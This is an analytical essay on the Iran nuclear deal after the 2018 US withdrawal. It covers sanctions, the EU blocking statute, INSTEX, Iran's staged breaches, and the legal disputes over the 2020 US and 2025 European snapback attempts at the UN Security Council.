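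In the journal version of their paper, the two economists report that one quarter's shock has a small effect, but that two years of sanctions can explain up to 60 percent of the unpredictable variation in growth. Many Iranian social media users took the paper to mean that sanctions explain only 20 percent of Iran's economic problems, according to Bourse & Bazaar's *The Simple Reason Iran’s Economy Stopped Growing*. That reading confuses the effect of one quarter's shock with the effect of lasting sanctions.

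An older approach, the synthetic control method, compares Iran with a weighted average of other countries chosen to resemble it before sanctions. Gharehgozli used it in 2017 and concluded that the sanctions of 2011 to 2014 had reduced Iran's output by as much as 17 percent. Laudati and Pesaran distrust the method in this case because Iran has had no sanctions-free period since 1979 to use as a baseline. The two approaches give different estimates of the loss, but both estimates are large.

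### The blocking statute

The EU tried to stop its companies from complying with the American sanctions. In August 2018 it added the reimposed sanctions on Iran to the list covered by its blocking statute, a law it had passed in 1996 when American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya first threatened European firms. The statute barred European firms from complying with the listed measures unless the European Commission gave permission, which they could seek by showing that disobeying would seriously harm them. It also barred EU courts from enforcing foreign judgments based on the sanctions, and it let firms that suffered losses sue whoever had caused them.

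A German firm that broke the statute risked a fine of up to €500,000, a tiny fraction of what BNP Paribas had paid the United States. A company could also leave Iran and cite commercial reasons, or give none.

The EU's Court of Justice took up that loophole in a case that Iran's Bank Melli brought after Telekom Deutschland cancelled the bank's telephone and internet contracts. Telekom's parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States. The judges ruled in December 2021 that a firm may normally end a contract without giving a reason, but if the evidence suggests it was obeying American sanctions, it must prove it had another reason. If it cannot, a court must still weigh the firm's likely losses against the purpose of the statute. By the time of the ruling, most large European companies had been out of Iran for three years. The statute probably made some of them more careful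 about how they explained leaving, but there is little sign that it persuaded any to stay.

### A payment channel with one payment

In January 2019 Britain, France and Germany founded a company called INSTEX, the Instrument in Support of Trade Exchanges, to let firms trade with Iran without bank transfers between Europe and Iran. Suppose a German company sells medicine worth €1 million to an Iranian hospital, while a French shop buys €1 million of Iranian carpets. The French shop pays the German company, and the hospital pays the carpet maker. INSTEX would match the debts in Europe, and an Iranian counterpart would do the same in Iran.

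This method works only to the extent that trade is balanced, and without oil, Europe sold much more to Iran than it bought. If European firms sold goods worth €100 million and bought €20 million in return, matching could settle €20 million, and someone would have to supply the remaining €80 million in euros. Bourse & Bazaar's *Iran Trade Mechanism INSTEX is Shutting Down* reports that European governments never solved this problem. Its author, who had helped write the first public proposal for such a company, recalls that junior diplomats with little knowledge of trade ran it at first, and that officials in finance ministries and central banks were reluctant to help. Meanwhile, France's finance minister was calling for European economic sovereignty.

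INSTEX completed its only transaction in March 2020, an export of blood-treatment medicine worth about €500,000. In 2021 its managers began working towards a French banking licence, which might have let it process payments itself, but the attempt stopped in early 2022. In early 2023 the ten European governments that by then owned the company decided to close it.

The shareholder states blamed Iran for the liquidation of INSTEX. According to the UK government's *The 10 INSTEX shareholder states have decided to liquidate INSTEX* (2023), Iran agreed to one transaction and then blocked every other proposal for political reasons. Bourse & Bazaar accepts that Iranian officials were dismissive and did not fully cooperate, but puts most of the blame on the Europeans, who took more than a year to process a single sale. Both accounts are plausible. Iran's obstruction can explain why there was no second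 transaction, but not why INSTEX never handled oil when it was meant to make up for lost oil revenue.

France tried a larger remedy in the summer of 2019, a credit line of about $15 billion that Iran would repay with future oil. France sought American consent and did not get it.

### An order from the World Court

Iran found one court where it could challenge the renewed sanctions, the International Court of Justice, which is the UN's court for disputes between states. The Court can hear a case only if both sides have accepted its authority, and the nuclear deal did not provide for that. But Iran and the United States had signed a treaty of friendship and commerce in 1955 that sent disputes to the Court, and it was still in force despite the 1979 revolution and the hostility that followed. Iran sued under it on 16 July 2018, arguing that the sanctions broke the treaty's promises of free trade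 and payments.

The judges gave a binding preliminary order on 3 October, summarised in the International Court of Justice's *Alleged Violations of the 1955 Treaty of Amity* (2018). The United States relied on an exception in the treaty for nuclear materials and essential security interests. The judges thought this might cover much of what Iran complained about, but not goods needed for humanitarian purposes or safe flying. They unanimously ordered the United States to remove obstacles to exports of medicines, medical devices, food, farm products and aircraft safety parts, and to make sure that payments for them could go through.

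OFAC already exempted most sales of food and medicine, so the order mainly added aircraft parts and payments. It gave Iran no relief on oil or banking, and private banks could still refuse to handle the exempt payments. On the same day, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced that the United States was ending the 1955 treaty, as The Iran Primer (2018) reports. The case continued because Iran had already filed it, but ending the treaty prevented new complaints under it. The Court confirmed its jurisdiction in 2021 but had not decided the merits by 2026, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Case A-34*.

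### A year of waiting

Iran had no way to penalize the United States, but it still controlled its own compliance with the deal. The two countries had barely traded since 1979, so Iran could not threaten American exporters. It held no American money as security, and the deal did not provide for compensation. Snapback could restore sanctions only on Iran, and Iran's 2018 complaint had brought only promises from the remaining participants.

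Iran kept to the deal for a year after the United States left. Two weeks after the November 2018 sanctions took effect, IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano again told the agency's board that Iran was keeping its commitments, according to Tasnim's *Iran Honoring Commitments under JCPOA, IAEA Says*. Iran had reasons to wait. It was still selling oil under American exemptions from the sanctions, the Europeans were promising a payment channel, and its good record kept the United States isolated.

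Iran's reasons to keep complying weakened quickly in spring 2019. The oil exemptions ended at the start of May. On 3 May the United States announced that it might penalise anyone who took Iran's surplus enriched uranium in exchange for natural uranium, and that it would no longer permit others to store Iran's excess heavy water. Iran had relied on these exports to stay within the limits on both materials while its plants kept running. It could still have complied by diluting the uranium or slowing production, but the deal no longer brought in oil money.

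### Five steps out

On 8 May 2019, the first anniversary of the withdrawal, Iran's Supreme National Security Council announced that Iran would stop observing those two limits. Iran gave the remaining participants 60 days to restore its oil sales and banking links, and threatened further steps if they did not. The Europeans rejected the ultimatum. In June, Amano told the IAEA's board that he was worried about the rising tension and called on Iran to implement its commitments in full, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA focus on verification and development*.

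| Iran's announcement | Limit it stopped observing | What it then did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May 2019 | 300 kg of low-enriched uranium gas; 130 tonnes of heavy water | Passed the uranium limit by 1 July and the heavy-water limit in November |
| 7 July 2019 | Enrichment to 3.67 percent | Enriched to about 4.5 percent |
| 5 September 2019 | Restrictions on research with newer centrifuges | Installed more advanced machines and began enriching with them |
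| 5 November 2019 | No enrichment at Fordow | Fed uranium gas into the centrifuges there |
| 5 January 2020 | Number of centrifuges in operation | Kept the 5,060 older machines at the main Natanz plant for the time being |

Iran spaced its steps beyond the deal's limits about two months apart, which left time to negotiate between them. It kept admitting inspectors under the Additional Protocol, so other governments could see how far it had gone, and it said it would reverse every step once it received the sanctions relief it was owed. Its uranium was enriched to 4.5 percent, far below the level normally used in a bomb. By February 2020, however, Iran held about 1,020 kilograms of enriched uranium, five times the limit, and it was gaining experience with better centrifuges that would remain even if it returned to the limits.

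Iran's pressure worked poorly because most of it fell on governments that could not lift American sanctions. Britain, France and Germany wanted the deal to survive, but each Iranian breach made it harder for them to defend. The Trump administration had already rejected the deal and could cite the breaches as a reason for more sanctions.

### Countermeasure or breach?

Besides the deal's own wording, Iran could appeal to the law of countermeasures, which the UN's International Law Commission codified in 2001. Under that law, a state may temporarily stop performing its obligations towards a state that has wronged it, to make that state comply. It must first call on the other state to stop, its response must be proportionate to the injury, and it should as far as possible choose measures it can undo.

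Iran's conduct meets several of these conditions. It protested for a year, gave notice, exceeded the deal's limits in stages and promised to return to them. Losing most of its oil exports was a severe injury, and Iran's initial response did not bring it near weapons-grade uranium.

A countermeasure may be aimed only at the state that committed the wrong, but Iran had made its promises to seven other parties. It could not exceed a uranium limit in response to the United States without also breaking its promises to the other six. The deal was a political commitment, however, so on a strict view Iran needed no legal excuse for exceeding its limits, just as the United States had needed none for leaving. The argument about countermeasures therefore matters mostly to those who think that Resolution 2231 made the commitments legally binding.

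The E3 responded in January 2020 by referring Iran to the Joint Commission. They said they had kept their commitments, including by lifting sanctions and trying to support trade through INSTEX, and that Iran had no legal grounds for reducing its compliance. Iran replied in substance that the E3's promises of July 2018 had produced nothing.

The Europeans were right that they had not broken the deal in the way the United States had, since their sanctions stayed lifted. But Iran had accepted nuclear limits in return for trade, and European governments could offer only permission to trade. Iran had a strong case against Washington and a much weaker one against the Europeans, yet its only remedy, reducing its own compliance, affected both equally.

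## Could the United States use snapback after leaving?

By February 2020 the E3 had postponed their complaint against Iran indefinitely, and in April the Trump administration began planning its own. Only a "JCPOA participant State" could use snapback, and Trump had announced the end of American participation two years earlier. *United States Fails to Secure Multilateral Snapback Sanctions Against Iran*, a note in the American Journal of International Law (2021), reports that his administration argued the United States was still a participant.

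The administration was in a hurry because the UN restrictions on Iran's trade in conventional arms would expire on 18 October 2020. On 14 August it asked the Security Council to extend them indefinitely. Only the Dominican Republic joined the United States in voting for the draft (Gowan, Pradhan and Rafati, *Behind the Snapback Debate at the UN*, International Crisis Group, 2020). Russia and China voted against, and the other eleven members abstained. The E3 also disliked the expiry and had suggested extending the restrictions by six months or a year, but no version suited both Washington and its opponents. Snapback needed no supporting votes and would bring back an arms embargo with no end date.

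Secretary of State Mike Pompeo notified the Council on 20 August 2020 that Iran was in significant non-performance of the deal. His notice, which the US ambassador to the UN, Kelly Craft (2020), circulated as *Letter dated 20 August 2020 from the Permanent Representative*, listed six breaches, all taken from an IAEA report, including enrichment at Fordow and a uranium stockpile over the limit. He also cited the E3's complaint of January 2020 as evidence that other governments had already tried to settle the matter. The argument that followed was therefore mainly about whether the United States could still complain, rather than about Iran's conduct.

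### Thirteen objections and no vote

The E3 objected within hours. They wrote that any action based on the American notice would be "devoid of any legal effect", according to GPIL's *Germany opposes U.S. interpretation of UN Security Council resolution 2331 (2015)*, a record of German practice in international law. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members, all except the United States and the Dominican Republic, opposed the claim in writing. Niger, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, South Africa and Tunisia, all elected members, argued in their *Letter dated 20 August 2020 from the Permanent Representatives* (2020) that the deal and the resolution were "inextricably linked", so a state that left one lost its rights under the other.

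Indonesia's ambassador, Dian Triansyah Djani, was the Council's president for August, so he responded in two roles. As Indonesia's representative, Djani (2020) wrote to the Council's president in *Letter dated 21 August 2020 from the Permanent Representative of Indonesia* that the American letter did not count as a notification. As president, he gave the Council a more cautious reason on 25 August, saying he was "not in the position to take further action" because many members had "contesting views". Niger took over the presidency in September and stood by his decision, according to The Jakarta Post's *New UN council president stands by dismissal of US sanctions move* (2020).

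After a valid notice, the Security Council's president would have had to submit a draft on keeping the sanctions lifted. American diplomats lobbied Indonesia and Niger to submit one, intending to veto it. The objecting members had good reason to refuse. Even with thirteen votes in favour, the American veto would have brought the sanctions back, and holding the vote would have implied that the notice was valid. On 31 August the United States vetoed an Indonesian resolution on counter-terrorism, and other members saw the veto partly as a reprimand to Indonesia.

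Pompeo declared on 19 September 2020 that the UN sanctions were back. In its *Letter dated 21 September 2020 from the Permanent Representative* (2020), the United States dated their return to midnight Greenwich Mean Time on 20 September, even though no resolution to continue the sanctions relief had been introduced or voted on. It also called on the UN Secretariat to re-create the old sanctions committee and its panel of experts.

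The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had already written that he would do nothing "pending clarification by the Security Council", according to CBS News' *U.S. says Iran sanctions back on, but the world is ignoring Washington*. Israel supported the American position, but most governments ignored it and treated the arms restrictions as having expired on 18 October. The United States threatened to penalise anyone who broke the measures it claimed to have restored. It also added sanctions on arms transfers and Iranian banks, which it could have imposed without any claim about the UN.

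The Biden administration gave up the claim a month after taking office. It withdrew the three American letters of 2020 in the United States' *Letter dated 18 February 2021 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i* (2021) and accepted that the old UN sanctions remained terminated.

### The American case

Resolution 2231 lists the United States among "the 'JCPOA participants'". Craft (2020), in *Letter dated 21 August 2020 from the Permanent Representative*, argued that this label worked like a defined term in a contract, so it covered every state on the list unless the Council amended it. Craft added that the Council could easily have limited the right to trigger snapback to states "currently" participating, but had not.

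Craft also pointed to the word "State" in paragraph 11, which excludes the EU. She inferred that the drafters had considered who should have the right to use snapback and had chosen only this restriction. She further argued that the definition would be pointless if it did not control the meaning of the later paragraphs.

Her remaining argument was that the United States had broken no law. The deal was a political commitment. The UN Charter requires members to carry out what the Council "decides", but the Council had only "endorsed" the deal and "called upon" states to support it. On this view, when the United States restored its own sanctions, it stopped honoring a political promise but kept all its legal rights.

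FDD's *Debunking the Legal Argument Against a U.S. Snapback* (2020), by Richard Goldberg, a former member of Trump's National Security Council staff, added evidence of what American negotiators had intended. Obama had said that if the United States believed Iran was breaking the deal, no other state could "block our ability to snap back" the sanctions. But he was describing a United States still in the deal, so his remark does not settle whether it could use snapback after leaving.

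The wording gave the United States a serious argument, because neither text dealt with a participant leaving. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Program and U.N. Sanctions Reimposition* (2025) adds that no Council resolution ever changed the American status. But the list may only record who the participants were in July 2015. On that reading, it would still show which states could be participants, without guaranteeing that each would remain one.

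Craft compared the list with a 2020 resolution on Mali, which defined "the Malian parties" as the government and two coalitions of armed groups. She correctly pointed out that no state could remove one of those parties by its own declaration. But the comparison is weak because the Mali resolution urged those groups to act, whereas Resolution 2231 gave its participants a power to enforce a deal that the United States had left.

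### The case against

Twenty-two international lawyers argued the opposite in Völkerrechtsblog's *Note on The United States’ Claim to Activate the Snapback Mechanism* (2020). They read "participant" in its ordinary sense, as a state that is taking part when it complains. The United States had been unusually clear that it was no longer taking part. Trump's May 2018 memorandum was titled "Ceasing U.S. Participation in the JCPOA", and American officials had attended no meetings under the deal since then. Pickering and Luers recall that on the day of the withdrawal, when a reporter asked about the UN sanctions, Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, said the United States was not using Resolution 2231 "because we're out of the deal". In 2020 Bolton still opposed the deal, but he called the administration's position "legally incorrect".

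The lawyers also relied on the resolution's purpose, which was to support the deal. The Council had urged all states to help carry out the deal. *The Controversy about the Iranian Nuclear Sanctions Snapback* (Weller, 2020) describes snapback as a means of enforcing the arrangement, "not a tool to destroy it from the outside". Weller adds that a state outside the deal could no longer take its complaint to the Joint Commission first, but the resolution had only encouraged that step.

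A third argument relied on the International Court of Justice's 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia. South Africa had governed the territory under a mandate from the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor. The UN General Assembly ended the mandate in 1966 because South Africa had violated it, but South Africa stayed. The court held that a party which "disowns or does not fulfill its own obligations" cannot keep the rights it claims under the same relationship. The lawyers applied this to the United States, which had restored its sanctions but still wanted to use snapback.

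The principle is appealing, but it fits this case imperfectly. South Africa's mandate was legally binding and a UN body had formally ended it, whereas the deal was political and the Council had never ended American participation. The opponents therefore needed to show that the United States had broken a legal obligation. Weller suggests that good faith might have given American promises some legal force, because Iran had relied on them and cut its programme. The lawyers suggested that the obligation came from the Council, which had called upon all states to support the deal in the same words it used to call upon Iran to stop work on certain missiles. But several governments had defended Iran's missile launches on the ground that "calls upon" was not binding, so they could hardly treat the same words as binding on Washington.

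The objectors had the better case, mainly because of the ordinary meaning of "participant" and the purpose of the resolution. Their case did not depend on the Namibia opinion. The American reading was grammatically possible, but it would have let a state renounce every commitment in the deal and keep only the power to end it. No court ruled on the question, and the thirteen objecting governments also had political reasons for their position. The four elected members, for instance, wrote that preserving the deal should come first.

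Weller finds it ironic that the United States could easily have ended the deal by staying in it and using snapback. The voting rules would have allowed this, but a complaint would have been hard to justify in May 2018, when Iran was keeping its commitments. Iran might not have exceeded the limits later if the United States had stayed.

### An automatic rule that officials had to start

On paper, snapback took effect without anyone having to approve it. FDD argued that the 30-day clock ran whether or not the Council scheduled a vote, and the resolution's text supports this. But only a valid notification could start the clock, and the resolution did not say who should decide whether a notification was valid.

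In practice the president of the Council decided the question by taking no action. Larry Johnson, a former UN assistant secretary-general for legal affairs, had publicly recommended that the president consult the members, report a lack of consensus and take no further step. FDD objected that Russia or China should have had to propose a motion that the United States lacked standing, and that without one the president should have presumed the notice was valid.

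Each approach has a serious flaw. FDD expected the United States to use a double veto against such a motion, which would have let it decide for itself whether it had the right to complain. Under Djani's approach, a Council majority could stop snapback by writing letters, which the drafters had designed the procedure to prevent. This did little harm in 2020 because the claim was weak. But a later Council president could use the same reasoning against a much better claim, and because the presidency changes every month, an accuser would have to consider who held it.

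The International Court of Justice could have given an opinion only if a UN body had asked for one, and the Council did not ask. The Court would also have been too slow, since it took almost eleven months to answer the Council's question about Namibia and snapback allowed 30 days.

Even after a valid notification, the Secretariat and national governments would have had to put the sanctions into effect. The Secretariat supports sanctions committees and expert panels and publishes the lists of people whose assets governments must freeze. Governments then have to write the measures into their own law and tell customs officers and banks to apply them. Gowan and colleagues point out that UN sanctions can be legally binding without a panel to monitor them, so the Secretariat's inaction did not settle the legal question. But it meant that shipping companies and banks saw no change at the UN, and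 their only reason to behave differently was the fear of American penalties, which they already had.

### Would a clause on departed parties have settled it?

The drafters could have added a sentence on what happens to a state's right to use snapback when it leaves the deal. Each possible rule would have led to a different result in August 2020, when the United States tried to use snapback, and each would have left a different problem.

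| Rule | Could the United States have complained? | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| A state loses the right when it announces that it is leaving | No | A state could stop performing and announce nothing |
| A state loses the right when it stops performing | Probably not | Someone must decide who has stopped performing |
| A named state keeps the right until the Council removes it | Yes | A permanent member could veto its own removal |

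The rule based on an announcement would have been the easiest to apply, since Trump announced the withdrawal publicly and signed a memorandum. It would also have discouraged leaving, because a government would have known that it was giving up its power to restore the UN sanctions. But a careful government would avoid the announcement. The Trump administration could have restored every American sanction in 2018, kept sending a diplomat to the Joint Commission and described itself as a dissatisfied participant.

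A rule based on performance would prevent this, but it would need a judge, which the deal lacked. Iran and the E3 already disagreed about whether Europe had kept its promises on trade, so Iran could also have used such a rule to challenge a European complaint. A rule that let a state keep the right to use snapback after leaving would have been clear, but Iran would have had little reason to accept it, because a state could have left, cut off Iran's oil income and then punished Iran for responding.

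Any of these rules would have worked better with an official to apply it. Treaties usually have a depositary, a government or organisation that keeps the official list of members and records when one leaves. If Resolution 2231 had given the secretary-general that task, the Council's president could have checked the list instead of asking fourteen other governments for their views. The Trump administration might still have declared the sanctions restored, but its argument would have been much weaker under a rule that departing members lose the right to use snapback. If the rule had let them keep that right, the objecting governments would have lost their argument. No rule would have changed what the governments wanted, and those that wanted the deal to survive might have been slow to apply sanctions even after a valid American complaint.

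The drafters would also have needed a rule for rejoining. When the United States withdrew its snapback letters in February 2021, Iran's ambassador to the UN, Takht Ravanchi (2021), wrote that this did not make the country a participant again or give it any rights under the deal or the resolution. Biden had offered to rejoin if Iran returned to the deal's limits. If the United States had rejoined, it would presumably have regained snapback that day, and a later president could have used it, along with the US veto, to restore the UN sanctions within 30 days.

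## Why did Britain, France and Germany use snapback in 2025, and was it lawful?

After the United States dropped its claim in February 2021, Britain, France and Germany were the only Western governments that could still use snapback. They waited more than four years while Iran went far beyond the deal's limits, then used it on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before it was due to expire.

### Enrichment to 60 percent

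On 23 February 2021, Iran stopped carrying out its remaining commitments, including the Additional Protocol. That year it began enriching uranium to 60 percent, which takes very little further work to bring to weapons grade.

In December 2024 Iran sped up its production of 60 percent enriched uranium at Fordow by feeding two cascades uranium already enriched to 20 percent instead of 5 percent. By May 2025, according to the IAEA, Fordow could make more than 34 kilograms of 60 percent uranium a month. The agency assumes that a state might be able to build a bomb from material containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or about 42 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Fordow alone could make that much about every five weeks.

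| | Limit under the deal | 13 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | 202.8 kg | 9,874.9 kg |
| Highest enrichment | 3.67 percent | 60 percent |
| Uranium at 60 percent | None | 440.9 kg |
| Centrifuges installed | 6,104 at two plants | More than 20,000 at three plants |

Inspectors could still visit the enrichment plants under Iran's safeguards agreement, and they had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms. But they could no longer follow the rest of the programme. In June 2022 Iran removed all the surveillance equipment the IAEA had installed under the deal. The agency then lost track of how many centrifuges and rotors Iran was building, and says it can never restore that record. Iran could have sent uncounted centrifuges to a secret plant.

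### The Vienna talks and the sanctions Europe kept

From April 2021 to February 2022, the remaining participants met in Vienna to negotiate Iran's return to the deal's limits and the United States' return to the deal. The EU's coordinator proposed terms in March 2022 and again in August. Iran refused both packages, according to *Iran nuclear* (2025), a letter from the foreign ministers of Britain, France and Germany (the E3). The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry statement on the United Kingdom, Germany, and France's unlawful actions* (2025) maintains that Iran was ready to restore the deal in December 2022 but the Western governments failed to do so. The two accounts describe different months, so both could be true.

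On Transition Day, 18 October 2023, the UN's limits on Iran's missile trade expired and the EU was due to end more of its own sanctions. In September the E3 had told the EU's foreign policy chief, Josep Borrell, that they would not lift theirs. According to Borrell's statement on their letter, the EEAS's *JCPoA* (2023), the reason they gave was that Iran had been breaking the deal since 2019 and that their complaint of January 2020 had not resolved the matter.

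The deal let a government stop meeting its own commitments only once the dispute procedure had failed. The E3 acted as though it had failed, although Borrell's open-ended extension had left that unclear. Few governments would have ended sanctions on schedule for a country so far outside the deal's limits. But the E3 had openly withheld relief that the deal promised on a fixed date, which gave Iran a stronger complaint against them than it had in 2020.

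### The board's finding and the June strikes

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement. The resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), dealt with undeclared nuclear work, most of it old, rather than with the deal's limits. The agency had concluded that three undeclared sites belonged to a structured programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s, and that Iran kept nuclear material or contaminated equipment from the programme at one of the sites, Turquzabad, until 2018. Nineteen of the board's 35 members voted for the resolution, three voted against and eleven abstained, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). The board put off deciding when to report Iran to the UN Security Council.

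Iran's safeguards obligations came from a binding treaty and did not depend on sanctions relief, so the American withdrawal from the nuclear deal could not excuse Iran's breach of them. But snapback covered only breaches of the deal itself, so the finding that Iran had breached its safeguards obligations helped Britain, France and Germany politically without adding to their legal grounds.

On the same day, Iran told the IAEA that it was setting up a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to see it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning. The United States joined the attacks, which continued until 24 June. From satellite images, the IAEA judged that the strikes had extensively damaged the underground plants at Natanz and probably caused very significant damage at Fordow. The agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of June, and on 2 July Iran enacted a law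 suspending cooperation with it.

Iran no longer appeared to be enriching, but the IAEA could not say where the 440.9 kilograms of 60 percent uranium were. *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (Davenport, 2025) says Iran had probably moved the uranium to tunnels at Isfahan, which were too deep for American bombs to destroy. The attackers had struck the tunnel entrance, so Iran itself may have been unable to reach the uranium.

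### An offer to delay, and a deadline

In July the E3 offered to delay the decision by supporting a single extension of Resolution 2231, including snapback, if Iran met three conditions: direct talks with the United States without preconditions, a return to its safeguards obligations, and steps to deal with its highly enriched uranium. *The Iran Snapback Mechanism* (Berendsen, 2025), a paper by a Dutch officer for a group of international officers attached to US Central Command, puts the proposed delay at up to six months. On 8 August the E3 warned the UN that they were ready to trigger snapback if Iran had not accepted the offer by the end of the month.

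The American government pointed out in August that the E3 could have used snapback at any time since 2019. The E3 had waited because using it would probably have ended both the talks and the remaining inspections. By the summer of 2025, the talks had failed and inspectors could not see the uranium, so waiting protected little. Their power to use snapback would also expire on 18 October.

The E3 could in principle have waited until mid-September, but Russia would take over the Council's presidency in October, as Security Council Report notes. A notice sent in September would have run into October, when Russia could have declined to act on it, as Indonesia did as president with the American notice in 2020. If the E3 acted in August, South Korea would hold the presidency when the sanctions were due to return.

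The E3 met Iranian diplomats in Geneva on 25 August without reaching agreement. The next day Iran announced that inspectors were back in the country and could visit the Bushehr power reactor, which the strikes had not touched (Davenport (2025), in *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran*). On 28 August the three governments notified the Security Council that they believed Iran was in significant non-performance. Their notice describes each government as "acting individually" (E3 (2025)). One valid notice was enough, so a legal flaw in one government's standing would not have affected the other two.

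### Thirty days, two votes

On 9 September Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, and the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, agreed in Cairo on how to resume inspections. They did not publish the text. Iran would reportedly submit a report on its highly enriched uranium and then negotiate how the bombed sites would be inspected. Its Supreme National Security Council apparently had to approve the result. Grossi said the agreement set out clear procedures for inspections, but Araghchi said the nature of access was still to be discussed. The agreement had no timetable, and nobody could have checked Iran's compliance with it before the 30 days ran out.

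South Korea had already submitted the draft that Resolution 2231 required, which would have kept the sanctions lifted. The Council voted on it on 19 September. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour. Nine members voted against: Britain, France, the United States, Denmark, Greece, Panama, Sierra Leone, Slovenia and Somalia. Guyana and South Korea abstained (United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*).

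The draft was five votes short, so it would have failed even if no member had a veto. The nine members that voted against it would have been just enough to impose new sanctions in the ordinary way, had they all supported them, but Russia and China could have vetoed those sanctions. In 2025, the reversed vote therefore kept two permanent members from blocking a majority. American officials had emphasised in 2015 that it could let one state overrule the rest of the Council, but that did not happen here.

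Negotiations continued during the UN General Assembly the following week. Russia and China proposed extending the resolution until 18 April 2026, but on 26 September the Council rejected this by the same vote, 4 to 9 with 2 abstentions. The draft encouraged Iran and the IAEA to keep working together and urged the original participants to resume talks, but it set no conditions. Denmark and Sierra Leone objected to the lack of conditions, and Slovenia wanted precise ones before it would support more time, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The old sanctions returned at 8 p.m. in New York on 27 September (midnight GMT).

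### Had the E3 used the dispute procedure?

Iran, Russia and China said the notice was void. Their main procedural objection was that the E3 had gone to the Security Council without finishing the steps in paragraph 36 of the deal. Russia said the Joint Commission had never met to consider the complaint of January 2020. The E3 replied that the EU's coordinator had confirmed the referral the same day. They added that the Commission had met several times, including at ministerial level, and that the E3 had tried to resolve the dispute for far longer than the required period.

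Russia had a point about the procedure, since no minister or official ever declared the extended first stage over. But the deal required a complaining state to describe its "good-faith efforts to exhaust" the procedure, a lower standard than completing every step. Berendsen thinks that the E3 skipped the preliminary steps to meet the October deadline, and that this was justified only if their letter of 8 August counts as evidence of such efforts. Berendsen's test seems too narrow, since nearly eleven months of negotiation in Vienna are better evidence than a letter.

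Britain's representative also gave the Council a simpler answer on behalf of the E3, that paragraph 11 of Resolution 2231 required only a notification. An article on the legal blog Opinio Juris defends the opposing view that the paragraph should be read together with the deal, because the Council annexed the deal to the resolution. That is a reasonable way to read a legal text, but the wording of paragraph 11 favours the E3.

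The E3 could be accused of inconsistency, because they had rejected Iran's justification for exceeding the limits partly on the ground that Iran had not completed the same procedure. Legally, the two cases differed. Paragraph 36 of the deal made that procedure a condition of the right to stop performing, which Iran was claiming, while the E3 relied on a paragraph of the resolution that had no such condition. Even so, the E3 had held Iran to a stricter standard than they applied to themselves.

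### Had the E3 kept their own promises?

The other main objection was that a government in breach of an agreement cannot enforce it. The Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) accused the E3 and the EU of failing to make up for the American sanctions, not lifting their own on Transition Day, and adding new ones on Iranian airlines and shipping companies. Araghchi told the Council in July that the E3 had forfeited their status as participants. In support, Iran, Russia and China quoted the World Court's 1971 opinion on Namibia, which opponents of the American snapback claim had also cited in 2020.

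The argument was much weaker against the E3 than against the United States. The E3 had never left the deal, had kept their main economic sanctions lifted for years after Iran exceeded the deal's limits, and had set up the INSTEX payment channel. Opinio Juris also notes that the World Court has repeatedly refused to dismiss claims at an early stage on the ground that the claimant had itself acted wrongly. The article suggests Iran would do better to rely on good faith and reciprocity.

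Reciprocity does not clearly favour Iran, however. Iran called its 2019 breaches a remedy for the American withdrawal, and the E3 cited Iran's breaches to justify their 2023 decision. Iran then cited that decision as a reason the E3 could not complain about breaches that had begun four years earlier. If a state lost its right to use snapback by breaking any promise, an accused party could block snapback just by pointing to a failure by its accuser, and nobody could rule on how serious that failure was.

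Iran also called the timing bad faith, because the E3 acted after Israel and the United States, a former participant in the deal, had bombed its nuclear sites. Iran's anger is understandable, but the resolution required the complaining state to believe that Iran was breaking the deal, and the E3 plainly believed this. Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium was 48 times the limit. Iran's representative told the Council that it had not breached the deal, presumably because Iran regarded its departures from the deal's terms as lawful remedies.

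The E3 had the stronger legal case, mainly because they were still participants and Iran's breach was large and well documented. RUSI's *Snapback*, from a London defence institute, says they were "fully within their right". No court has ruled. Russia and China say that no snapback took place and that the sanctions ended for good when Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025. They and Iran repeated their objections in a letter to Grossi six days later, published in IRNA's *Invocation of snapback is legally flawed* (2025). The IAEA's board took the opposite view in June 2026, when it voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, for a resolution that treats the restored ban on enrichment as a current obligation (IAEA).

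### What the threat produced

Iran made concessions as the deadline approached. It had suspended cooperation with the inspectors in July, but by September its foreign minister had signed an agreement on their return. None of its offers fully met the E3's conditions.

| The E3's condition | What Iran offered | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Direct talks with the United States, without preconditions | A meeting with the E3 and American officials together | Direct talks |
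| Return to safeguards obligations | Visits to Bushehr; the Cairo agreement | Dates for access to the bombed sites |
| Steps on highly enriched uranium | A report, at some later date | The report itself |

France and Iran disagree about how close they came to an agreement in the last week. France's envoy said that "Iran preferred to postpone everything" (Massoud, *UN Security Council blocks bid to delay Iran 'snapback' sanctions*). Araghchi said he and the French had made progress on a framework, but France could not get American approval for it. He gave no details, so it is hard to tell how much Iran had conceded.

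The condition on talks was partly outside the E3's control. Iran refused to give up enrichment, while the US energy secretary told the IAEA in mid-September that Iran must completely dismantle it. The restored resolutions also required Iran to suspend enrichment, although the 2015 deal had allowed it within limits. Grajewski (2025), in *The Countdown to Prevent Another Iranian Nuclear Crisis Just Began*, argued on the day of the notification that Washington needed to do more. The E3 could offer only a delay. They could not lift American sanctions or promise that there would be no more air strikes. Iran may also have feared that telling inspectors where its uranium was would show Israel and the United States where to bomb.

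The threat was also weaker than it would have been in 2016. American secondary sanctions had already cut Iran off from most foreign banks and oil buyers, so UN sanctions would probably do little extra economic damage, as Rome and Dugit-Gros had predicted in 2022. The approaching expiry made the threat believable, which it had not been in 2020, but left little time to turn a general promise about inspections into dates and visits.

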